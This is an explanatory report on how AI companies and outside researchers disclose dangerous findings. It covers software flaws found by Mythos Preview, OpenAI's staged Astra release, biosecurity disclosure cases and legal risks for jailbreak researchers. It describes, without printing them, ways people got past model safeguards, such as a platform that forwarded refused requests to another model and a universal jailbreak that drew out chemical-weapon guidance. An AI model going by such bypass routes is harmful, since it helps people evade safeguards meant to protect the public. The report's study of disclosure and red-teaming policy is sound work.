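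The reports went to 680 projects, and about 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports, or 63%, directly to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. It had not yet reported many of the flaws that the outside firms had confirmed, because it and the firms lacked the capacity.

Patching was already slow in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three explanations: most disclosure windows were still open, maintainers patch some flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

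The first explanation no longer applies to the early reports. By 22 May Anthropic had sent at least 1,480 of them, counting 1,129 unchecked reports and about 355 checked ones on serious flaws. Their normal deadlines, even with a 14-day extension, had passed by early September. On 2 November Anthropic knew of only 629 patches in total, so at least 850 early reports had passed the normal deadline without a known patch. Some of these will be false alarms or flaws that the maintainer does not consider worth fixing.

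Anthropic has three options when a window is about to close on an unpatched flaw, and each has a cost:

- It can publish on time. Users who can protect themselves without a patch then learn that they need to, but attackers learn about a flaw that still exists everywhere.
- It can extend the window. This keeps the flaw from attackers who have not found it themselves, but removes the pressure to fix it.
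- It can send fewer reports in future. Maintainers get time to catch up, but they cannot fix flaws they have not heard of, and attackers with similar models may find those flaws first.

A deadline works best on a company that could fix a flaw but would rather spend its money on something else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and the threat of publication does not give them more time. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. In early April he was spending hours every day on security reports, many of them very good, according to a comment Willison quotes. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, calls the situation "high quality chaos".

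Maintainers can still act quickly when a flaw is serious enough. Stenberg announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the next version of curl would appear on 14 October, a few weeks early, because of one significant flaw. The release would also fix 21 less serious ones. Users knew when to expect the update, and attackers learned little beyond the number of flaws.

Such projects would benefit more from extra help with patching than from a longer window. Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can, and some of its donations pay for help with sorting reports. But someone who knows the program still has to check that a proposed patch works and breaks nothing else.

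### OpenAI's staged release of Astra

OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra much earlier in the process, while it was still evaluating the model. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" cyber capability. It told the news outlet Axios first and published the finding the next day (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

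OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was being open with the public and security experts about a possible shift in capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. The announcement gave defenders an early warning but little they could act on, because OpenAI named no software that needed fixing. The Glasswing partners, by contrast, had received a model they could use to search their own code.

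On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test the model used two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. A capability evaluation can thus produce new findings that the tester has to disclose.

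Two days later OpenAI released Astra broadly (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First official announcement | 7 April, after a leak | 7 August, during testing |
| General release | None, but a model of the same class followed after nine weeks | 3 September, after 27 days |
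| Who could use the full cyber capability | Partners chosen by Anthropic | Testers chosen by OpenAI, with more defenders to follow |
| Main protection | Restricted access | Safeguards, plus restricted access to advanced functions |

OpenAI relied more heavily on safeguards, which jailbreaks can sometimes get around. When testers tried jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, leaving roughly one in twelve for OpenAI's other filters to catch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

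Holding Astra back would also have achieved less in September than holding Mythos Preview back did in April, because Anthropic had been selling a Mythos-class model since June. Fortune (2026) points out that the "critical" threshold comes from OpenAI's internal policy. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard, decided that Astra met it, and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

### Commercial gain and independent evidence

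A company can profit from announcing that its model is dangerous, because customers and investors may take the warning as proof that the model is powerful. Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called Anthropic's announcement a "PR play" that had worked. He suspected that OpenAI then described its own model as just as frightening to regain some attention. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on an online forum, argues that readers should treat the documents released with a new model as advertising.

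The leaked files lend this view some support. Besides the draft announcement, they contained a plan for an invitation-only retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic also sells protection against the danger it announced. In the following weeks it launched Claude Security, which scans companies' code for flaws, and Glasswing participants pay for Mythos Preview once their credits run out. On the other hand, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales. The commercial motive doesn't show that the claims are false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people outside Anthropic.

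Little of that was available in April. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cybersecurity section of the model's 244-page safety document had no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Some press reports also left out important qualifications. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies 'thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities'*, for example, gave the model's success rate in the Firefox test without mentioning that the target lacked some of the browser's protections.

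Anthropic later published some of the missing figures. In April, human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By 22 May they had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that about 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical. If that 62% holds for all 6,202 flaws that the model rated this highly in open-source projects, nearly 3,900 of them are serious. This supports the claim of "thousands", although firms hired by Anthropic did nearly all the checking.

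Other critics doubted that the model was much better than its predecessors. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* describes an experiment in which Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert, tested eight cheap open-weight models on one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight found it. However, a known flaw is easier to test for, because the tester knows where to look and can recognise the right answer. Schneier makes a similar point about older models and adds that finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack. He accepts that the new models are better at turning flaws into attacks and that the danger is real.

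Mythos Preview's results vary widely between software projects. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that it found a single vulnerability in curl, and concludes that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Curl may have had fewer vulnerabilities left to find because other AI tools had already searched it.

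The AI Security Institute has the most independent evidence of what the model can do in an attack, because it does not sell AI models and designed its own tests. Its simulated attacks, which Anthropic also cites, support the claim that the model can carry out long attacks, at least on networks without active defenders. The simulations do not show how many serious flaws the model has found in real software. The patches are better evidence of that, because the maintainers who wrote them had no stake in Anthropic's reputation.

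Independent tests cannot resolve the objection that Anthropic alone chose who received early access. Its partners include some of the world's largest technology companies, while a water company that runs its own specialised software had to wait. Anthropic replies that many other organisations rely on the partners' software, so fixing flaws in it reduces the risk for billions of users. The fixes do reduce the risk for users who install them, but they do not protect software that only the water company uses. Anthropic has itself suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be better placed to do such work.

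## How findings on biological capability are published or withheld

Software makers can patch most of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, though many have been slow to do so. Few biological vulnerabilities can be fixed in this way, and a countermeasure such as a vaccine usually takes years.

A laboratory procedure published today will still work in ten years, when the equipment may be cheaper and AI systems will probably be better at explaining it. But withholding the procedure can hinder people working on defenses. Anthropic points out, for example, that scientists can make live vaccines only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

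A 90-day disclosure window therefore achieves little for most biological findings. People have mainly argued about what to leave out and who may see the rest.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1. This bird flu virus has killed many of the people it infected but does not spread easily between them. In the work they described, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had produced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt this way.

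The US advisory board NSABB wanted health officials to know what two H5N1 studies had found, but feared that the details would let others build such a virus. In December it advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without those details. Only selected scientists would have received the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice was not binding, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded both studies, agreed with it, and the journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

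Three months later, on 30 March 2012, the board changed its mind. The researchers had presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and then revised their papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought nobody could misuse the papers in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the data to help with monitoring viruses in animals and choosing vaccine strains. They also worried that if the papers were withheld, other countries would see the United States as hiding health information and would cooperate less.

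The board's six dissenters disagreed with the majority about what Fouchier's data showed and how much risk to accept. They thought the modified virus appeared to be both lethal and airborne. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread, and mutations selected in a laboratory might differ from those that arise in nature.

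The plan was to give the details to selected scientists, but no system for doing so existed. The board called for one in March and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, removing the details would also have kept them from health officials in countries where the virus was circulating.

The NIH endorsed publication on 20 April, but the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The December advice had delayed the two papers by four to seven months. Grant's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle* reports that a Dutch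 court later upheld the export-licence requirement and that Fouchier's employer appealed.

The board thought researchers and funders should look for such problems early in a project. By the time a paper is ready for a journal, the experiment has been done and several people already know the method.

### Toxic molecules and disguised proteins

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model built to design medicines could propose toxic molecules instead. The model produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules and withheld the specifics.

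In this case, the researchers themselves decided what to leave out. Their announcement warned other companies that ordinary drug-design software could be misused, but it also gave attackers the idea. Readers could not check how many of the new molecules anyone could make, or whether they would be as toxic as the model predicted.

The next case came closer to the coordinated disclosure that software researchers practise. Companies that make custom DNA check their orders for sequences that resemble known hazards. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence so that it looks different, though the protein may still do the same thing. Before a workshop in October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to generate alternative sequences for a known toxin and sent them to four DNA companies. Virtually all of the sequences passed the screening,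 according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, advised the three researchers that they probably did not want to distribute their paper.

A larger team then tested the screening tools and developed an update before publishing. The results appeared two years after the workshop, in Wittmann and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and that the updated software still missed a small fraction of them. Microsoft calls testing and updating the tools before publishing a "cybersecurity-style response". This was possible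 because the weakness was in software and the team could identify the companies that needed to fix it.

Some variants still got through after a two-year delay, so not all the data was safe to publish. The team placed the sensitive data and code under managed access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking and why before releasing anything. The H5N1 board lacked this kind of system in 2012.

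The update has limits that no access scheme can remove. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that companies screen for known proteins of concern, and that it is still very hard to predict how dangerous entirely new ones are. The tests measured only whether a design got past the screening, and a design that does may no longer work as a toxin.

### What AI companies report about their biological tests

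Most AI companies face similar choices when they release a model, because they publish a report on it (called a model report or system card) that covers tests for biological misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, recommends sorting the information into three tiers. The table summarises its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

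| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations, and an example question with hazardous details removed |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers | Full descriptions of the feared attack, detailed methods, and techniques used to increase the model's abilities |
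| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government | Specific weaknesses in a model, its training data, private test data |

A company can share details of a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit suits a jailbreak, which may no longer work by then, much better than it suits a laboratory method.

The tier can also depend on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and the details should be less hazardous. One difficulty with varying disclosure this way is that if a company usually publishes its methods and then stops, attackers may conclude that the new model is worth trying.

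*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard for reporting on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, which safeguards were active, how well human experts did, and what result would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out. The criteria measure how clearly a company describes a test, not how good the test is. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company should give it to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and include that organisation's statement in the report.

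The two schemes differ on how much to publish about elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full abilities. STREAM calls for a detailed description in the public report, or a statement from an outside party instead. The Frontier Model Forum puts the details in the middle tier, though it acknowledges that many experts would publish them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM.

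| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margin of error on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
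| Results that would disprove the conclusion | No | No | No |

These were among the most detailed reports then available. All three predate STREAM, so the grades cannot show whether companies have improved since it appeared. The graders had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Example questions were missing even though the companies' own industry body had already recommended publishing one.

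Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version that requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers had no way to know that it hid the improvement. Epoch AI cites an average of 22.1% for expert virologists with internet access.

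Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison on the virology test favours Gemini because the experts took the harder version. Even so, the human scores that Google DeepMind left out were the most useful information for judging the risk, and publishing them would not have helped an attacker.

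### The scientists Anthropic cut off

Test results cannot show whether anyone would use a model to develop a biological weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of evidence in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which described five cases from its own platform. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to do this.

The blocked grant application described earlier led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the scientists worked at military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and told the authorities and the affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

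In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also allowed most of the work in two projects on toxins, because the same research could lead to painkillers or other medicines. A researcher on one of these projects had asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports.

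Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It said it was not accusing them of intending harm and that identifying them could endanger them. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* likewise attributes the omissions partly to uncertainty about the researchers' aims. Anthropic also said it was withholding the names of the biological agents, but it named the virus or family of viruses in three cases. It may have meant only the exact strains.

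These omissions protect people who may have done nothing wrong, but they also make the report impossible to check. An outside virologist who knew the institution and the experiment could say whether the work was ordinary vaccine research. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it uses the cases to argue for its restrictions and for selling access to its models' strongest biological abilities only to approved users. But it also included facts that weaken the alarming interpretation. A search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic says the cases do not show an imminent threat.

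### When an omission protects the public and when it hides a weak test

Suppose a company reports that its model failed a test of planning dangerous virology work, but leaves out how the testers prompted it. The testers may have spent 500 hours and found techniques that an attacker could build on, or they may have asked each question only once. The published result would be the same in both cases, and so would the explanation that the details are too sensitive.

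When a company leaves a detail out of its published findings, readers can first ask whether that detail could help an attacker. Many omitted details could not, so the company needs another reason for withholding those.

| Missing detail | Could it help an attacker? | What the company can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores, number of questions, margin of error | Very unlikely | The detail itself |
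| Test questions | Yes, if they describe hazardous work | One example with the hazardous terms removed |
| Elicitation techniques | Yes, if they worked | The general approach, the hours spent, and a statement from an outside reviewer who saw the rest |
| A working jailbreak | Yes | An outside reviewer's confirmation that the developer has blocked it |

A reviewer's statement is useful only if the reviewer saw the withheld material and was free to disagree. In 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report with access to material that the public has not seen. That part covered the automation of AI research rather than biology. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Readers of a biological report need the same kind of judgement, and they need to know who the reviewer was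 and what the reviewer was allowed to see.

By August 2026, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing new US models but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

Outside researchers who hold back evidence create the same problem for readers. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some conversations in which chatbots discussed biological weapons but kept others back as too dangerous. If he is right about the danger, the public should not see the strongest evidence. An independent biologist could read the withheld conversations in private and say publicly whether they contain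 anything that a search engine would not find. A company that pays for biological jailbreaks under a non-disclosure agreement could allow the same check.

### Proposals for controlled access

Anthropic concludes from its cases that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through trusted-user programmes, in which the company checks who its customers and their institutions are and keeps enough data to notice misuse. A filter works only from the request, and a request about a toxin looks the same whether the user wants a painkiller or a poison.

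Such checks would not settle every case. The bird flu researcher had what Anthropic called a "credible institutional context", so requiring proof of employment at a real laboratory would not have stopped them. A company would also have to decide which countries and employers to exclude. One company's restrictions can send users elsewhere, as with the platform that forwarded refused requests to another model. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, on Cremieux's blog, an anonymous biologist argues that Chinese models would make up the difference in under a year, and that researchers would meanwhile lose access because of imagined scenarios. The cases Anthropic later published partly answer the complaint that the scenarios were imagined, but not the point about other models.

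*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes controlled access to findings rather than to models. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a permanent centre where government and company experts can exchange classified information, beginning with biology. Companies would report suspicious behaviour and dangerous capabilities, and learn from intelligence agencies which threats are real. The centre would also assess the hazards of releasing dual-use data. Few company staff could take part, because security clearances are slow to obtain and limited to US citizens.

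One obstacle Hersman describes resembles the one Fouchier faced in 2012. Export-control law can make it an offence to share information that would help someone build a weapon, even if the recipient wants to prevent an attack. A laboratory that is unsure whether the law covers a finding is safer saying nothing. Hersman suggests that a formal centre could clarify who may receive such findings, though she thinks changing some of the restrictions may require new legislation.

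Controlling access to the main AI model may not be enough either. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* warned that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that don't appear when each is tested separately. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological datasets and manufacturing. A test report that covers only the model can therefore be accurate but still understate the danger, unless it lists the tools the model could use.

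## Why outside researchers publish too early or stay silent

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to publish about their own models, an outside researcher decides what to publish about a model that belongs to someone else. She cannot fix it, restrict access to it or delay its release. She tests the model, reports her findings to the company, waits for a response, and publishes. At each of these steps she may have reasons to publish too early or to say nothing.

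### Testing against the terms of service

A developer's terms of service are a contract with every user, and its usage policy normally forbids asking for help with weapons or cyberattacks. But a researcher can only find out whether a model gives such help by asking for it, so she usually breaks the contract by running the test.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. It found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited common safety testing, such as jailbreaks. Some companies had promised not to take legal action against security researchers, but these promises covered traditional problems such as breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

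Some of this has changed. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for certain jailbreaks. In January 2026 CyberScoop reported that HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for many companies, was building a framework to protect people who study flaws in AI systems. But in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that testing for harmful outputs still violates developers' usage policies, and that existing promises may not apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

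A company that objects to a test can close the researcher's account. This does the company almost no harm, but the researcher may need the account for all her other work on the model. The risk also affects which models people test. In 2024 much outside testing used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them on their own computers without an account that could be closed.

New laws could make companies stricter with security researchers. Disclose.io reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none has a safe harbour for security research done with AI (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026). A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A developer could comply by blocking anything that looks like an attack, including a researcher's test of her own equipment.

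### US anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law from 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one was given. Companies can also sue under it, though they usually have to show a loss of at least $5,000. For years researchers worried that breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, which would have let any company make more conduct criminal by rewriting its terms.

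Two court decisions have made this much less likely. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles and fake job advertisements, which the websites' terms did not allow. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. concluded that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. Other courts do not have to follow a district court's ruling.

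The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) applies everywhere in the country. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the Act covers people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not settle whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

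A researcher who types forbidden questions into a chatbot from an ordinary account is in a similar position to Van Buren. The company has given her access, and she is using it for a purpose the company does not allow. A prosecution for the test alone is therefore unlikely to succeed.

Her position is weaker if the developer bans her and she opens a new account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook without authorisation because it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. None of these rulings prevents a developer from suing her for breach of contract.

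### Why tests for harmful outputs may fall outside the Justice Department's policy

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Under its definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

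The first part is hard to apply to AI research. Suppose a researcher finds inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. She can plausibly say that she found a security flaw. If she instead asks a model ordinary questions about growing a virus and it answers them all well, she has learned something important about its biological capability. But the model worked as designed and she bypassed nothing, so it is unclear whether the policy covers her.

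The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that researchers who test for discrimination or inaccuracy have the same problem, because their work may not count as "security" or "safety" research. People who test for dangerous capabilities are better placed, since preventing a cyberattack or a biological attack clearly promotes safety. But the policy only guides federal prosecutors. It does not stop a state prosecutor from bringing charges or a company from suing, and the department can change it.

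### Copyright law and the exemption refused in 2024

Another US law forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Congress added this rule, section 1201 of the Copyright Act, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that companies have often used it to retaliate against security researchers. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and one of them already covers good-faith security research.

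In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a further exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI. In Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a policy group and several academics asked for the exemption to cover good-faith AI research in general, not only work on security or safety. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Librarian refused.

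The reasons for the refusal were more favourable to researchers than the result. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 does not apply to several common techniques in the first place:

- using jailbreak prompts to get around a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban;
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

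If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for one of these, the researcher can point to this conclusion. But it is weaker protection than an exemption, because a court could disagree with the Office. Someone who breaks encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security also probably still violates the law. The rules on opening a new account after a ban are confusing too, because the Copyright Office does not treat it as bypassing a lock, but a court could still treat it as unauthorised access under the anti-hacking law.

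The next round has begun, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) grouped the new proposals into ten classes on 28 October 2026. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The Office does not say in its overview whether any class covers AI research. It intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until 2030.

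### The UK and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act, passed in 1990 without a defence for good-faith research, makes unauthorised access a crime. EU member states write their own hacking offences within common minimum rules, so the same test can be lawful in one country and risky in another. Since 2023, Belgium has protected security researchers who meet certain conditions. Latvia held a public consultation on a safe harbour for researchers until 28 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). As in the United States, a law written to protect people who look for security flaws may not cover someone who tests what a chatbot will explain.

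### Reporting to a company that may not answer

A researcher with a finding needs someone to send it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes.

Google prefers that people report problems through the buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can label an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but can't describe the method that produced it or find out whether anyone acted on the report. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon,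 and received only an automated reply.

This is one person's experience, and SpaceXAI may have fixed the problem without telling him. But a researcher who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company is working on a fix or ignoring her report. If she believes nobody has read it, publishing may seem like the only way to get the model fixed.

Google gives a different reason for its approach, arguing that a programme built around individual reports is unsuitable because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with only a few examples. If so, a report is useful straight away and a short disclosure window would be enough, but if Google is right, a deadline might expire before any company could meet it.

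When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it may hear back from one company within a day and never hear from another. If she publishes once the first company has blocked the jailbreak, she puts the other companies' users at risk, but if she waits for all of them, the slowest company decides when she can publish. No organisation yet handles such reports for the whole industry, although the FLARE-AI project released a tool in July 2026 that sends them to the CERT Coordination Center.

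### Rewards that require silence

Bug bounty programmes pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run them for jailbreaks that get past their biological safeguards. Testing under these programmes does not conflict with the terms of service, because the company authorises it, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Accepted applicants receive free access to a model and a set of harmful biological questions, which they try to make the model answer. They may publicly disclose that the programme exists and that they take part. They may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may publish anything they submit.

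OpenAI's terms are similar. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, placed all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. The programmes OpenAI opened in July and August 2025 had the same clause. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants still sign a non-disclosure agreement, though the announcement does not describe its scope.

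Anthropic also has a more open channel for jailbreaks that draw out cyber capabilities. It set up this channel after the US government reportedly caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be suspended within days of its release because of an alleged jailbreak. The table compares the three, using Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description of the cyber channel.

| | Anthropic, biological | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, cyber |
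|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Highest reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the finder publish after a fix? | Only with Anthropic's consent | Not under the terms of April 2026 | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Can the finder tell other developers? | Only with Anthropic's consent | Not clearly | Yes |

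The companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy when the findings involve biology. The model's answers could help someone carry out hazardous work even after the company has blocked the jailbreak, and the jailbreak may still work on another company's model. But these risks do not justify stopping a participant from saying, months after a fix, that she broke the safeguards and how long the company took to respond. The risk to another company's model is also a reason to warn that company, which the agreements make difficult.

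Companies follow more open rules for ordinary software flaws. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google promises to publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers can remove their names. However, Google's programme excludes jailbreaks, so the rule will not help someone who finds one.

From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws it reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic argues that another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The same argument could apply to jailbreaks, but someone who reports one through Anthropic's biological programme has no date after which she may publish.

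### Waiting while others search

A researcher who has not signed an agreement can choose how long to wait before publishing. If she waits, she risks losing academic credit, which goes mainly to whoever publishes first, and she doesn't know who else is looking for the same capability.

Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak, and there is a 10% chance each month that someone else publishes it. If she waits three months, the chance that she loses the credit is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If she waits a year, it is about 72%. A short waiting period is therefore easier for her to accept, and a company that keeps asking for more time gives her a growing reason to stop cooperating.

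The true monthly risk is unknown, but it has probably risen. Google says its security programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, partly because researchers use AI to search for flaws. Duplicates show that people often find the same flaw independently, at least in ordinary software.

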